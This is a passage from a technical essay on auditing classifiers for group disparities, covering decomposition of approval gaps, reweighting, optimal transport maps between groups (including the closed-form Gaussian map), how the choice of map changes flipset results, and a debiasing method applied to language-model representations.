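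Averaging the two decompositions can hide a serious disagreement between them. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) warns that the choice of reference group can reverse the conclusions of an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. If the lender approved 55% of junior and 45% of senior applicants in group 1, with everything else unchanged, the gap would still be 18 points. At group 0's rates, composition would still account for 10.5 of them. At group 1's rates, a larger share of senior applicants would lower approvals, so composition would account for −3 points and treatment for 21. The averages, 3.75 points for composition and 14.25 for treatment, match neither calculation.

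It seems better to report both orders and explain what each one measures. The 6-point figure is more relevant to a complaint about how the lender treats its present applicants, because it compares the two sets of approval rates on group 0's actual mix of jobs. The 10.5-point figure suits someone who wants to know how much making job levels more equal would help under the lender's current practice.

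### The same split for a classifier

Now let a classifier make the decisions, and let it take the protected attribute s as an input along with the features x. Write h(x, s) for its decision, or for its probability of approval. If X follows group 0's distribution and T is an exact transport map from group 0 to group 1, the gap is

E[h(T(X), 1) − h(X, 0)] = E[h(T(X), 0) − h(X, 0)] + E[h(T(X), 1) − h(T(X), 0)].

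The first term on the right changes people's features and leaves the recorded attribute at 0. The second changes only the recorded attribute, so it measures the classifier's direct use of it. In the other order,

E[h(T(X), 1) − h(X, 0)] = E[h(X, 1) − h(X, 0)] + E[h(T(X), 1) − h(X, 1)],

where direct use comes first.

If job level and group are the lender's only inputs, these formulas reproduce the numbers above. Transport moves 30 of every 100 people in group 0 from junior to senior jobs. Each of them gains 35 points at group 0's rates, which raises the group's average by 10.5 points.

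Every exact map gives the same totals, for the same reason that every exact map gives the same overall gap. An auditor who can query the classifier can find them without a map. Running group 1's records with the attribute set to 0 gives the average of h(T(X), 0), and running group 0's records with the attribute set to 1 gives the average of h(X, 1). The 6-point figure therefore comes from editing one field, which measures direct use but is a poor test for stand-ins.

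The size of the treatment part depends on which features the auditor includes. Suppose the classifier ignores the protected attribute but uses income, and applicants in group 1 earn more than applicants in group 0 with the same job level. A split by job level alone would still show a treatment part, even though the classifier treats people with the same inputs alike. Once x contains all of the classifier's inputs, the treatment part is zero and the whole gap is composition. A treatment part in a coarse split is therefore a reason to look for missing features before concluding that the classifier uses the protected attribute.

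### Counting people differently instead of moving them

Auditors often have a record of past decisions but cannot query whoever made them. DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux (1996) faced this problem in *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages, 1973-1992*, when they asked what US wages in 1988 would have looked like if workers had still had the attributes of the 1979 workforce. Their method keeps every worker's attributes and wage the same but changes how much each worker counts.

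For the two groups of applicants, the weight is

ψ(x) = P₁(x) / P₀(x),

where P₀(x) and P₁(x) are the shares of each group with features x. A junior applicant in group 0 gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and a senior one gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Out of 100 applicants, the 80 junior ones now count as 50 people and so do the 20 senior ones. The weighted approval rate is 42.5%.

DiNardo and colleagues illustrate the idea with men who had 12 years of education and 10 to 30 years of experience. Between 1979 and 1988, the unionised share of this group fell from 47% to 35%. Restoring the 1979 level means counting each union member in the 1988 data as 0.47/0.35, or about 1.34 men, and each non-member as 0.53/0.65, or about 0.82.

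With dozens of attributes, most combinations are too rare for an analyst to count. Bayes' rule offers a way around this:

ψ(x) = [Pr(s = 1 | x) / Pr(s = 0 | x)] × [Pr(s = 0) / Pr(s = 1)].

The analyst now needs only a model that predicts a person's group. DiNardo and colleagues used a probit model, a standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict whether a worker came from the 1979 or the 1988 sample. An auditor would predict the protected attribute from the other features in the same way.

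Reweighting and exact transport give the same total:

Σ P₀(x)ψ(x)h(x, 0) = Σ P₁(x)h(x, 0) = E[h(T(X), 0)].

The first step holds because P₀(x) cancels, and the second because the moved group follows P₁. (With continuous features, integrals replace the sums.)

DiNardo and colleagues call it "a misuse of language" to say that these wages would have prevailed in 1988 with the older workforce, because a different workforce might also have changed how employers paid each kind of worker. This is less of a problem for a fixed classifier, whose rule stays the same whoever applies. But a lender with a fixed amount of money to lend can't simply raise one group's approvals to 42.5%, and it may retrain the classifier when its applicants change.

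Their results also depended on the order in which they changed the factors. They split the change in wages among the minimum wage, unions, other worker attributes, supply and demand, and a remainder. Since the minimum wage and unions came first, they repeated the calculation in reverse order to check that they hadn't exaggerated the importance of these two, and both remained important.

### Where reweighting and transport part ways

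Reweighting works poorly when group 0 has few applicants at some level of seniority. If only two of its 100 applicants were senior, each would have to count as 25 people. A common measure of how much information remains after reweighting is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It is 64 for the original 100 applicants but would be only about 8 with two senior ones. With no senior applicants at all, P₀(x) would be zero for that level and the weight would be undefined.

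Transport can still move people into senior jobs in that case, and the auditor can run the classifier on them. The outputs are the classifier's actual decisions, although they may be close to arbitrary if the training data contained no senior members of group 0. When people make the decisions, transport doesn't help, because nobody has observed how they treat such applicants.

Reweighting also gives no individual pairs. It can't produce a flipset, since no applicant acquires a counterpart.

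Both methods can change some features and leave others alone. DiNardo and colleagues first reset the 1988 union share to its 1979 level among workers with the same other attributes, then reset the distribution of those attributes. This needs a model of union membership but no pairing of workers. With transport, an auditor can copy one feature from each person's counterpart and keep the rest of the person's record. Unlike the total for the whole change, the result may then depend on which map the auditor uses.

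Suppose half of each group has a degree. Nobody in group 0 has a senior job, while in group 1 every graduate has one and nobody else does. The classifier approves only graduates with senior jobs, so the approval rates are 0% for group 0 and 50% for group 1. Giving each member of group 0 only the job level of their group 1 counterpart raises group 0's rate to 50% if graduates are matched with graduates, but leaves it at 0% if they are matched with non-graduates.

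Koh (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups*, uses optimal transport to settle the pairing. Koh first averages the two orders to separate composition from treatment, as Kitagawa did. The method then divides the composition part among the features by switching them one at a time to the counterpart's values, in every possible order, and averaging the change that each feature makes. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain. In the example with degrees, it divides the 50 points as follows:

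| Matching | Job level | Degree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal: graduates with graduates | 50 | 0 |
| Random | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| Reversed: graduates with non-graduates | 25 | 25 |

Degrees are equally common in both groups, so giving them half the credit looks odd. Koh's main argument for the optimal match is that switching features between two groups with identical distributions should change nothing. In that case, optimal transport pairs each person with an exact twin, while random matching creates new combinations of features. Koh also proves that the choice of matching makes no difference if the outcome, averaged over the two groups' rules, is a sum of separate contributions from each feature. The choice matters for classifiers with strong interactions between features.

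Koh's one real application is to body mass index (BMI) rather than a classifier. Koh used samples from 730 British and 1,864 American men to split a BMI difference of 0.53 into two parts. Only 19% of it was due to composition, meaning the mix of 53 types of gut bacteria. The other 81% was due to how the same bacteria relate to BMI in each country, but Koh notes that this part also includes the effects of everything left out of the model, such as diet and age.

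The largest effect for a single type of bacteria was 0.076, and Koh gives no error margins for any of these effects, so their ranking may be mostly noise. The switched records were also impossible, because the bacterial measurements have to be mathematically consistent with each other, so Koh had to adjust them before running the model. A hiring audit that switches one feature at a time would face a similar problem with, say, age and years of experience.

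### A mix chosen to close the gap

*Repairing without Retraining* (Wang, Ustun and Calmon, 2019) combines reweighting with transport to repair a classifier that its user has bought and can't retrain. Its "counterfactual distribution" is a mix of features for the worse-off group that minimizes a chosen disparity. Economists usually use the term for a distribution of outcomes, such as the wages young workers would earn with older workers' qualifications.

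If a classifier ignores the protected attribute, giving one group the other's mix of features always closes the gap in approval rates, which achieves demographic parity. It may not close a gap in error rates, because these also depend on the true outcomes, which may relate to the features differently in the two groups. In one constructed example, the gap in false-positive rates is 25.1 points. Giving the worse-off group the other group's mix widens it to 43.6 points, while a third mix brings it to zero.

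To find such a mix, Wang and colleagues start with equal weights for everyone in the worse-off group. They estimate how the disparity would change if people with features x became slightly more common, and call this ψ(x), which is different from the ψ used in reweighting. They multiply each weight by 1 − εψ(x), where ε is a small step size, resample the group with the new weights, and repeat until the disparity stops falling. Optimal transport then matches the original group to the resampled one with the lowest average squared distance. When someone from the worse-off group applies, the repair draws a match at random using the probabilities in the coupling, and gives the classifier the match's features instead of the applicant's.

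They tested this with logistic regression on the Adult census data and on ProPublica's data about COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. In the table, AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen person whose true outcome is 1 above a randomly chosen person whose true outcome is 0.

| Data and measure | Group adjusted | Gap before, points | Gap after, points | AUC before | AUC after |
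| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult, share predicted 0 | Women | 17.8 | −0.7 | 0.895 | 0.758 |
| Adult, false negatives | Women | 16.1 | 0.4 | 0.895 | 0.880 |
| Adult, false positives | Men | 9.8 | 0.2 | 0.829 | 0.714 |
| COMPAS, share predicted 0 | White | 7.9 | 1.8 | 0.704 | 0.667 |
| COMPAS, false negatives | White | 13.7 | 8.8 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| COMPAS, false positives | Non-white | 8.7 | −2.9 | 0.732 | 0.680 |

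The repair nearly closed the gaps on Adult and narrowed those on COMPAS. Wang and colleagues call the effect on accuracy minor, but a fall in AUC from 0.895 to 0.758 does not seem minor. They also say that the repair helps the group it changes, on average, which seems doubtful for white defendants. Judging by the error rates, a prediction of 1 in the COMPAS data seems to mean "will reoffend", and if so, the repair narrows the gap by labelling more white defendants as high risk.

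For an audit, the new mix is more informative than the repair. To equalise predictions on Adult, the procedure raised the share of women who were married from 18% to 39%, compared with 63% of men. It raised the share of women with a master's degree or doctorate from 6% to 13%, although only 7% of men have one. The share of women in blue-collar jobs barely changed, from 5% to 4%, although it is 34% among men. These changes show which features raise the classifier's predictions, but little about how women differ from men.

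Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the randomness is a problem in lending, because a rejected applicant could apply again and get a different answer.

### When the mix itself is unfair

The usual objection to all these decompositions is that the composition part may itself reflect discrimination. Suppose group 0 has fewer senior applicants because employers passed its members over for promotion. The lender's report would still attribute 10.5 of the 18 points to job levels, and a reader might conclude that most of the gap has a legitimate explanation. In *The challenge of measuring labor market discrimination against women*, Oaxaca raises the related difficulty of whether people can agree on which qualifications are relevant.

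Identifying where a gap comes from does not excuse any part of it. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, which compares ethnic and gender groups in the UK, treats the composition part as unequal exposure to social conditions that affect mental health, and so as part of the inequity. In the loan example, the 10.5 points are a rough estimate of how much the missed promotions lower group 0's approval rate. The estimate is rough because the people who missed out might not, if promoted, be approved at the same rate as those who now hold senior jobs.

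This reply works as long as nobody uses the composition part as a defence. A lender that didn't cause the difference in job levels might still argue that job levels predict repayment, but it would need evidence. An employer that controlled the promotions has a much weaker case for using job level to explain a gap in its bonuses, for example. An auditor who thinks job levels are tainted can leave them out of the features, and all 18 points then count as treatment. That overstates the treatment part if some of the difference in job levels has other causes, and the lender's data can't show how much.

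## Two Gaussian groups: the map in closed form

An auditor can split an approval gap without pairing people across the groups, but needs a map to find out whose decisions flip. For most pairs of groups, the auditor can only approximate the optimal map numerically. Groups with Gaussian (normal) distributions are a rare exception, as *Statistical Inference for Bures-Wasserstein Flows* (2023) points out, because a short formula gives their optimal map exactly. They are a good test case because, with no estimation error, any disagreement between two exact maps must come from the choice of map.

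### The formula

With several features, a Gaussian group is an elliptical cloud of points. Its mean μ gives the centre. Its covariance matrix Σ gives the shape, with each feature's variance on the diagonal and the covariances between features everywhere else. Let the source group have mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, and let the target have μ₁ and Σ₁. For squared distance, the optimal map is T(x) = Ax + b, where

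A = Σ₀^(−1/2) (Σ₀^(1/2) Σ₁ Σ₀^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₀^(−1/2)

b = μ₁ − Aμ₀.

The square root Σ^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues whose square is Σ, and Σ^(−1/2) is its inverse. Martin Knott and Cyril Smith derived the map in 1984. The distance between the groups is

W₂² = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² + tr(Σ₀) + tr(Σ₁) − 2 tr[(Σ₀^(1/2) Σ₁ Σ₀^(1/2))^(1/2)],

where tr, the trace, adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is the cost of moving the group's centre. The rest is the cost of changing its shape, and its square root is the Bures–Wasserstein distance between the two covariance matrices.

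With one feature, A is the ratio of the standard deviations, σ₁/σ₀. Someone 1.5 standard deviations above the source mean gets a counterpart 1.5 standard deviations above the target mean, so the map matches people by percentile.

To use the formula on real data, an auditor plugs in the sample means and covariances. With eight features, as in the Chicago audit, that takes 44 numbers per group and no neural network. The inverse of A also gives the optimal map in the opposite direction, so the two directions always pair the same people, which was not true of the learned maps in FlipTest.

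The formula requires Σ₀ to be invertible. *Procrustes Metrics on Covariance Operators and Optimal Transportation of Gaussian Processes* (2018) gives this as the condition that guarantees a unique optimal map. The condition fails if some feature never varies in the source group. For example, if nobody in the source group works overtime, but overtime in the target group varies independently of everything else, the optimal coupling has to spread each source person over many levels of overtime, so no single counterpart exists.

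### Why symmetry makes it optimal

An affine map turns a Gaussian group into another Gaussian group, so it reaches the target exactly if it produces the right mean and covariance. For the covariance, this means

AΣ₀Aᵀ = Σ₁,

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. Many matrices satisfy this equation. If R is any rotation, then Σ₁^(1/2) R Σ₀^(−1/2) does, so there are as many exact maps as there are rotations, and more if we allow reflections.

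Requiring A to be symmetric with no negative eigenvalues leaves only one. The equation becomes AΣ₀A = Σ₁, and multiplying it on both sides by Σ₀^(1/2) gives

(Σ₀^(1/2) A Σ₀^(1/2))² = Σ₀^(1/2) Σ₁ Σ₀^(1/2).

The right-hand side has exactly one square root with no negative eigenvalues, and solving for A gives Knott and Smith's formula.

This map is optimal by Brenier's theorem, because Ax + b is the gradient of the convex function φ(x) = ½xᵀAx + b·x. If A weren't symmetric, Ax + b wouldn't be the gradient of any function, and if A had a negative eigenvalue, φ wouldn't be convex.

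There is also a direct proof that doesn't need Brenier's theorem. Assume that both means are zero, since different means only add a fixed cost, and that A is invertible. For any two points x and y,

x · y ≤ ½xᵀAx + ½yᵀA⁻¹y,

because the right side minus the left is half the squared length of A^(1/2)x − A^(−1/2)y. The two sides are equal only when y = Ax. Now average over the pairs in any coupling. The right side becomes ½tr(AΣ₀) + ½tr(A⁻¹Σ₁), which equals tr(AΣ₀) whatever the coupling. So no coupling can make the average of X · Y larger than tr(AΣ₀), and the map y = Ax reaches that limit. The average cost is tr(Σ₀) + tr(Σ₁) minus twice the average of X · Y, so the map has the lowest cost.

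### Simpler covariances

If the groups have equal covariances, A is the identity matrix and everyone moves by the same amount, μ₁ − μ₀. For example, if women average two years less experience than men and the covariances are equal, every woman's counterpart has exactly two more years of experience than she does.

If the covariances are proportional, with Σ₁ = k²Σ₀, then A = kI. The map multiplies each person's distance from the group's mean by k in every direction. *Fairness Through Matching* (Kim et al.) shows that in this case the optimal counterpart can coincide with the one from a simple structural causal model.

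Two covariance matrices commute if Σ₀Σ₁ = Σ₁Σ₀, which means their ellipses have axes in the same directions. The formula then reduces to A = Σ₁^(1/2)Σ₀^(−1/2), which stretches each axis by the ratio of the standard deviations along it. The shape part of the squared distance becomes the sum of the squared entries of Σ₁^(1/2) − Σ₀^(1/2).

Kim and colleagues use that last expression for all Gaussian groups in one of their proofs, but it holds only when the covariances commute. In general, it gives the transport cost of the map Σ₁^(1/2)Σ₀^(−1/2), which carries one group exactly onto the other but is optimal only if it is symmetric. The error can be small: for Σ₀ = [[4, 0], [0, 1]] and Σ₁ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], the expression gives 0.80, while the true value is 0.77. Their formula for the optimal map is correct.

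### Groups that are not Gaussian

The direct proof does not require the groups to be Gaussian. The transport cost depends on a coupling only through its covariance, as *Optimal Transportation and Alignment Between Gaussian Measures* (2025) also notes. The distance formula is therefore a lower bound for any two groups with the given means and covariances, and a map Ax + b with a suitable A is always an optimal way to reach the distribution it produces. *On the Bures-Wasserstein distance between positive definite matrices* (2017) states this for any random vector with mean zero.

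The affine map may not reach the target distribution. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) describes a family wider than the Gaussians for which the map is exact, made up of elliptical distributions that share a radial profile. In an elliptical distribution, the lines of equal density are ellipses, and the radial profile describes how quickly the density falls away from the centre. Two multivariate t-distributions with the same degrees of freedom are an example. If the profiles differ, an exact map also has to move people inwards or outwards by different amounts, which no affine map can do.

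The Gaussian formula can miss a difference in the tails that matters a lot to a selective classifier. Suppose one group's test scores follow a normal distribution and the other's follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, with the same mean and variance. The formula maps every score to itself and gives a distance of zero. But a classifier that accepts only people scoring more than three standard deviations above the mean would accept 0.13% of the first group and 0.72% of the second.

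The Gaussian formula can be wrong even when the groups have equal covariances and equally light tails. Suppose one group is spread evenly over a square and the other over the same square rotated 45 degrees about its center. Their means and covariances are identical, so the formula again moves nobody, and about 17% of the source group stays in corners where the target group has no members. The errors can be even larger when groups consist of several clusters.

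### Three exact maps for the same applicants

Suppose a firm records job applicants' experience in years and their test scores in points, both measured from the average. In group 0, each feature has a variance of 1 and the two are uncorrelated. In group 1, each has a variance of 2 and their correlation is 0.5. Both means are zero, so

Σ₀ = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] and Σ₁ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]].

The firm accepts anyone with above-average experience and ignores the test score. It accepts 50% of each group, so demographic parity holds.

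Since Σ₀ is the identity matrix, A is the square root of Σ₁, and the rows of A are (1.366, 0.366) and (0.366, 1.366). An applicant with experience x₁ and score x₂ has a counterpart with experience 1.366x₁ + 0.366x₂.

Moving one feature at a time also gives an exact map. Matching experience by percentile first multiplies it by √2, or 1.414. In group 1, people with experience y₁ have an average score of y₁/2 with a variance of 1.5, so matching scores by percentile among people with matched experience gives a counterpart score of 0.707x₁ + 1.225x₂. Starting with the test score instead gives a different map with the same target.

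| Map | Counterpart's experience | Counterpart's score | Average squared distance | Share who flip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | 1.366x₁ + 0.366x₂ | 0.366x₁ + 1.366x₂ | 0.54 | 1/12 (8.3%) |
| Experience first | 1.414x₁ | 0.707x₁ + 1.225x₂ | 0.72 | 0 |
| Score first | 1.225x₁ + 0.707x₂ | 1.414x₂ | 0.72 | 1/6 (16.7%) |

Under the optimal map, an accepted applicant has a rejected counterpart if x₁ is positive but x₂ is below −3.732x₁. These applicants fill a 15-degree wedge on a graph of the two features, and the opposite wedge contains the rejected applicants with accepted counterparts. Group 0's distribution is circularly symmetric, so the two wedges together hold 30/360, or 1/12, of the group. Starting with the score widens each wedge to 30 degrees, while starting with experience closes both, because in that case the counterpart's experience always has the same sign as the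 applicant's.

The classifier accepts an applicant with slightly above-average experience, 0.2, and a poor score, −1. The experience-first map gives a counterpart with experience 0.28, whom the classifier also accepts. The optimal map gives −0.09 and the score-first map gives −0.46, and the classifier rejects both of these counterparts. These two maps lower the counterpart's experience because of the applicant's poor score, since people in group 1 with poor scores tend to have less experience.

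The data can't settle whether this applicant benefits from belonging to group 0. All three maps reproduce group 1's distribution exactly, and all three satisfy the condition that differences between people never reverse, although only the optimal map is the gradient of a convex function. An auditor might have causal reasons to move one feature before the other, but those reasons have to come from outside the data.

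The optimal map would also cause a problem for FlipTest's transparency report, which would rank experience and score equally even though the firm never looks at the score. The map changes each applicant's experience and score by the same amount, 0.366(x₁ + x₂). Among accepted applicants with rejected counterparts, both features are therefore higher than the counterpart's in every case, by 0.39 on average.

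### How many people can flip

The acceptance rates alone limit the size of the flipset. Let p be the source group's rate, q the target's, and t the share of people who are accepted and have an accepted counterpart. The other shares follow by subtraction:

| | Counterpart accepted | Counterpart rejected | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person accepted | t | p − t | p |
| Person rejected | q − t | 1 − p − q + t | 1 − p |
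| Total | q | 1 − q | 1 |

The people who flip are in the top right and bottom left cells, so their share is

(p − t) + (q − t) = p + q − 2t.

No cell can be negative, so t is at most the smaller of p and q, and at least the larger of 0 and p + q − 1. Putting these limits into the formula gives the range stated earlier, from |q − p| to the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q.

In the FlipTest hiring audit, the rates of 30% for women and 27% for men allow a flipset of anywhere from 3% to 57%, and the learned map produced one of 19%. If a classifier accepts 5% of each group, at most 10% of people can flip. A flipset of 8% would be close to that maximum, but small for a classifier that accepts half of each group.

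With rates of 50%, the limits are 0 and 100%, and exact linear maps reach every value in between. Because group 0's cloud is round, an auditor can turn it clockwise around its centre by any angle without changing its distribution, then apply the experience-first map. The share of flips is the angle divided by 180 degrees:

| Angle | Share who flip | Average squared distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0° (experience first) | 0 | 0.72 |
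| 15° (optimal) | 8.3% | 0.54 |
| 30° (score first) | 16.7% | 0.72 |
| 90° | 50% | 4.59 |
| 180° | 100% | 11.28 |

For comparison, pairing people at random has a transport cost of 6 and flips the classifier's decision for half of them. The last two rows have costs too high for reasonable matchings, but the costs of the first three are nearly the same.

### Passing an audit by choosing the map

When p = q, t can equal p, and nobody's decision flips. This is the earlier result of De Lara and colleagues that a classifier with demographic parity always passes under some coupling. Their result holds for any finite number of possible decisions, even if the classifier applies different rules to the two groups.

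An example from Kim and colleagues shows how the choice of map can mislead. A single feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups. A classifier accepts the upper half of one group and the lower half of the other, so parity holds even though people with the same feature value in different groups always get opposite decisions. The optimal map leaves every feature value unchanged, so every decision flips. A firm could instead present a map that moves the lower half up by 0.5 and the upper half down by 0.5. This map also matches the two distributions exactly, but no decisions flip under it.

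The reverse mistake is also possible. De Lara and colleagues give an example in which the two groups have the same distribution and the classifier ignores group membership, but the counterpart of x is 1 − x. If the classifier accepts everyone above 1/2, each person and their counterpart get opposite decisions.

A competent auditor would reject these maps because they move people much further than necessary. De Lara and colleagues' coupling, which pairs people at random within each decision, would also look suspicious in the job example, where its transport cost is 4.2, against 0.54 for the optimal map. The experience-first map is harder to object to because its transport cost is only 0.72 and it has a plausible description, yet it leaves the flipset empty. A firm that wants a clean audit could therefore try several sensible couplings and report the best result, without resorting to an absurd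 one.

De Lara and colleagues admit that they have no quantitative rule for choosing a coupling. The obvious safeguard is to choose the map before anyone sees the decisions. An auditor who can't justify one map over the others should report the results from all of them, and here the flipset ranges from 0 to 17%.

### Units and costs

Requiring the optimal map is not enough to prevent this kind of selection, because the result still depends on the units, as it did when the test scores were rescaled in the earlier example. Suppose the auditor multiplies experience by k before computing the map, then converts the counterparts back to the original units. Applying the Gaussian formula to the rescaled covariances gives a flipset of

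arctan(1/(2k² + √3)) / 180°,

with the arctangent in degrees.

| Multiplier for experience, k | Share who flip |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 16.5% |
| 0.5 | 13.4% |
| 1 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 3.3% |
| 12 | 0.1% |

The last row shows what happens if the firm records experience in months instead of years. Differences in experience then count for so much that the map pairs people with similar experience wherever possible, and almost nobody flips.

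The two one-feature-at-a-time maps are the extremes of this range. As k grows, the optimal map approaches the experience-first map, and as k shrinks towards zero, it approaches the score-first map. *From Knothe's rearrangement to Brenier's optimal transport map* proves a general version of this. The one-feature-at-a-time maps don't depend on the units, because percentiles don't, but the auditor has to choose which feature to map first.

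Standardising the features, as Black and colleagues did for FlipTest, is still a choice about similarity, since it makes one standard deviation of experience count as much as one standard deviation of hair length. Kim and colleagues use min–max scaling for continuous features, which subtracts the minimum and divides by the range, and is more sensitive to outliers. If one applicant with extreme experience doubled that feature's range, k would halve. Starting from k = 1, the flipset would grow from 8.3% to 13.4%.

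The units don't matter when the two groups' covariances are equal or proportional, because they remain so after any rescaling and the map comes out the same. An auditor can therefore get a rough idea of how sensitive the map is to units by comparing the two covariance matrices before computing it. The job example is sensitive because the features are correlated in one group and not in the other.

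Changing the cost function has similar effects, and the Gaussian formula doesn't apply to other costs, such as FlipTest's squared L1 distance. An auditor could also weight features by their relevance to the job. That seems the most defensible option when an expert can supply the weights, because it makes the judgement about similarity explicit.

### How *Fairness Through Matching* chooses a map

Kim and colleagues must choose a map before training a model on matched pairs. They also prove that this choice is unavoidable, because every model with roughly equal score distributions in the two groups already has a map that fits it. If the distributions differ by at most δ in total variation, a measure of how much probability two distributions place differently, then some exact map pairs people whose scores differ by at most 2δ on average. This extends De Lara and colleagues' result to models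 that only approximately satisfy parity.

They define a model's fair matching function as the map that makes the model look fairest. When two models have similar accuracy and similar gaps between groups, they suggest preferring the one whose fair matching function has the lower transport cost. In their example with opposite rules for the two groups, that cost is 0.25, while a classifier that accepts the upper half of both groups has a cost of zero. Under this approach to whitewashing, the firm may use whatever matching makes its model look best, and the auditor checks that matching's transport cost.

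If a classifier that makes yes-or-no decisions has demographic parity, a huge number of matchings produce no flips, so the auditor should look for the one with the lowest transport cost. In the job example, the experience-first map shows that this cost is at most 0.72, which is close to the overall minimum of 0.54 and gives little cause for concern.

For training, Kim and colleagues recommend the optimal map between the groups' features as the default. Their argument is about subsets of the population, such as people over 60. For a subset S, they bound the difference between the two groups' average scores by

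L × √(transport cost) + (difference between the groups' features within S) + (a constant × δ).

Here L limits how quickly the model's score can change with the features, the transport cost is the fair matching function's, and δ now limits the average difference between matched people's scores. A matching with a low transport cost tends to pair people within the same subset, so treating matched people alike also helps to equalise the subset. But the middle term can be large, and no choice of map reduces it.

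Their experiments offer some support. On Dutch census data, they trained models to predict who has a high-level occupation and compared four methods at the same overall gender difference in average scores. Among married people, their method left a gap of 20 percentage points between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions, while the other three left between 24 and 37. Among unmarried people, their method left a gap of 7 points, and one of the others left 6. They also report smaller gaps for older and younger people in German credit data, but that test set had only 200 people and the standard errors were often as large as the improvements.

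The alternative is to include the true outcome in the cost:

‖x₁ − x₂‖² + α|y₁ − y₂|,

where x₁ and x₂ are now two people's full sets of features, y₁ and y₂ are their outcomes, and α sets how much a difference in outcomes counts. A large α pairs people with the same outcome wherever possible. On the Adult census data, with a gap of 3.3 points between the groups' rates, this raised accuracy from 80.6% to 81.0% and reduced the average gap in error rates from 3.2 to 2.8 points. Those are small gains, and they came with a higher transport cost.

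An auditor of one of these models should not rely only on the map used in training. Training penalises differences in the model's output between the people that map pairs, so a small flipset under the same map shows that the training worked. It is weaker evidence about how the model treats people who are similar under another reasonable cost function.

### Moving biographies between genders

The Gaussian map has had a practical use in reducing gender gaps among classifiers that work on text. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, applied it to the lists of numbers that language models use internally to represent a passage. They looked for the affine map that changes men's representations as little as possible while giving them the same mean and covariance as women's. The solution is Knott and Smith's formula, and it doesn't require the representations to be Gaussian.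 (Their proof treats matching the covariance as a convex constraint, which it isn't. If both groups have covariance I, the matrices I and −I both satisfy it, but their average, zero, does not. The inequality used earlier gives the result without that step.)

They tested the map on short web biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. They turned each biography into a vector using one of three older language models (BERT, GPT-2 or Llama 2). They then moved the men's vectors to match the women's and trained a logistic regression to predict the profession.

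For each of the 28 professions, they measured the difference between men and women in the true positive rate, which for surgeons is the share of actual surgeons whom the classifier identifies as surgeons. They then took the root mean square of the 28 differences.

| Model | Gap with no change | Gap after matching means | Gap after matching means and covariances | Accuracy with no change | Accuracy after matching means and covariances |
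| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.093 | 79.9% | 78.5% |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.094 | 0.070 | 67.6% | 66.0% |
| Llama 2 | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.085 | 78.6% | 78.3% |

The full map reduced the gap by 40% to 58% and lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Matching only the means, which would be the optimal map if the covariances were equal, barely reduced the gap for Llama 2 and reduced it only a little for BERT. So in these two models, most of the correctable difference was in how the features vary together. But when Singh and colleagues classified the sentiment of tweets in African-American and Standard American English, shifting the mean worked about as well as the full map.

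A good part of the gap remained in all three models, which is not surprising because the map matches men to women only as whole groups, while the true positive rate compares them within one profession. Even an exact map between the groups could leave male and female surgeons with different representations, and this map matches only means and covariances.

Singh and colleagues repaired a classifier instead of auditing one. They retrained it after moving the men's features, and they didn't compare each man's prediction with his counterpart's. An auditor could use the same map by keeping a classifier fixed and counting the predictions that change. But a transparency report would help little, because it would rank hundreds of unnamed numbers instead of features like experience. Estimating the covariances reliably would also take a lot of data, since 768 features have about 295,000 distinct variances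 and covariances.

Researchers now call this kind of work representation engineering. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) separates methods that change a model's weights once from methods that change its activations on every new input. Singh and colleagues' map changes activations, and it moves only men, so applying it requires identifying who is a man. They used a small neural network that predicted gender from the representation with 96.8% accuracy. An employer who did the same would be processing applicants differently based on inferred sex, which could invite a claim of intentional discrimination even if it narrowed the gap.

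## Groups made of several clusters: where one affine map fails

The Gaussian formula describes each group by one centre and one shape. That suits a group whose members vary around a single typical profile, but many groups contain several clusters, such as junior and senior staff. A Gaussian mixture describes such a group as several Gaussian clusters, each weighted by its share of the group.

An affine map Ax + b turns a cluster with mean m and covariance Σ into one with mean Am + b and covariance AΣAᵀ. Because A and b are the same for every cluster, the map can only shift, stretch, rotate or reflect the clusters together. It can't split a cluster or change its weight. Delon and Desolneux (2019), in *A Wasserstein-type distance in the space of Gaussian Mixture Models*, show that two Gaussian mixtures are equal only if they have the same clusters with the same weights, once identical clusters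 are merged. An invertible affine map can therefore turn one group's distribution into the other's only if their cluster weights already match.

### An upper cluster that lands in the gap

Suppose a classifier uses one feature and accepts everyone above 1. Both groups have clusters at −2 and +2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The groups differ only in the share of their members in each cluster.

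| | Share in lower cluster | Share in upper cluster | Mean | Variance | Acceptance rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | 50% | 50% | 0 | 4.25 | 48.9% |
| Target | 80% | 20% | −1.2 | 2.81 | 19.5% |

The true gap is 29 percentage points. The affine map that matches the mean and variance is

T(x) = √(2.81/4.25) x − 1.2 = 0.813x − 1.2.

The affine map moves the lower cluster to −2.83 and the upper one to 0.43. About 39% of the moved group is between 0 and 1, where the target has only 0.5% of its members. Most of the upper cluster falls below the cutoff, so the map predicts an acceptance rate of 4.0%. The audit therefore reports a gap of 45 points.

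The mean and variance of the moved group are exactly right, so an auditor who checked only those would find nothing wrong.

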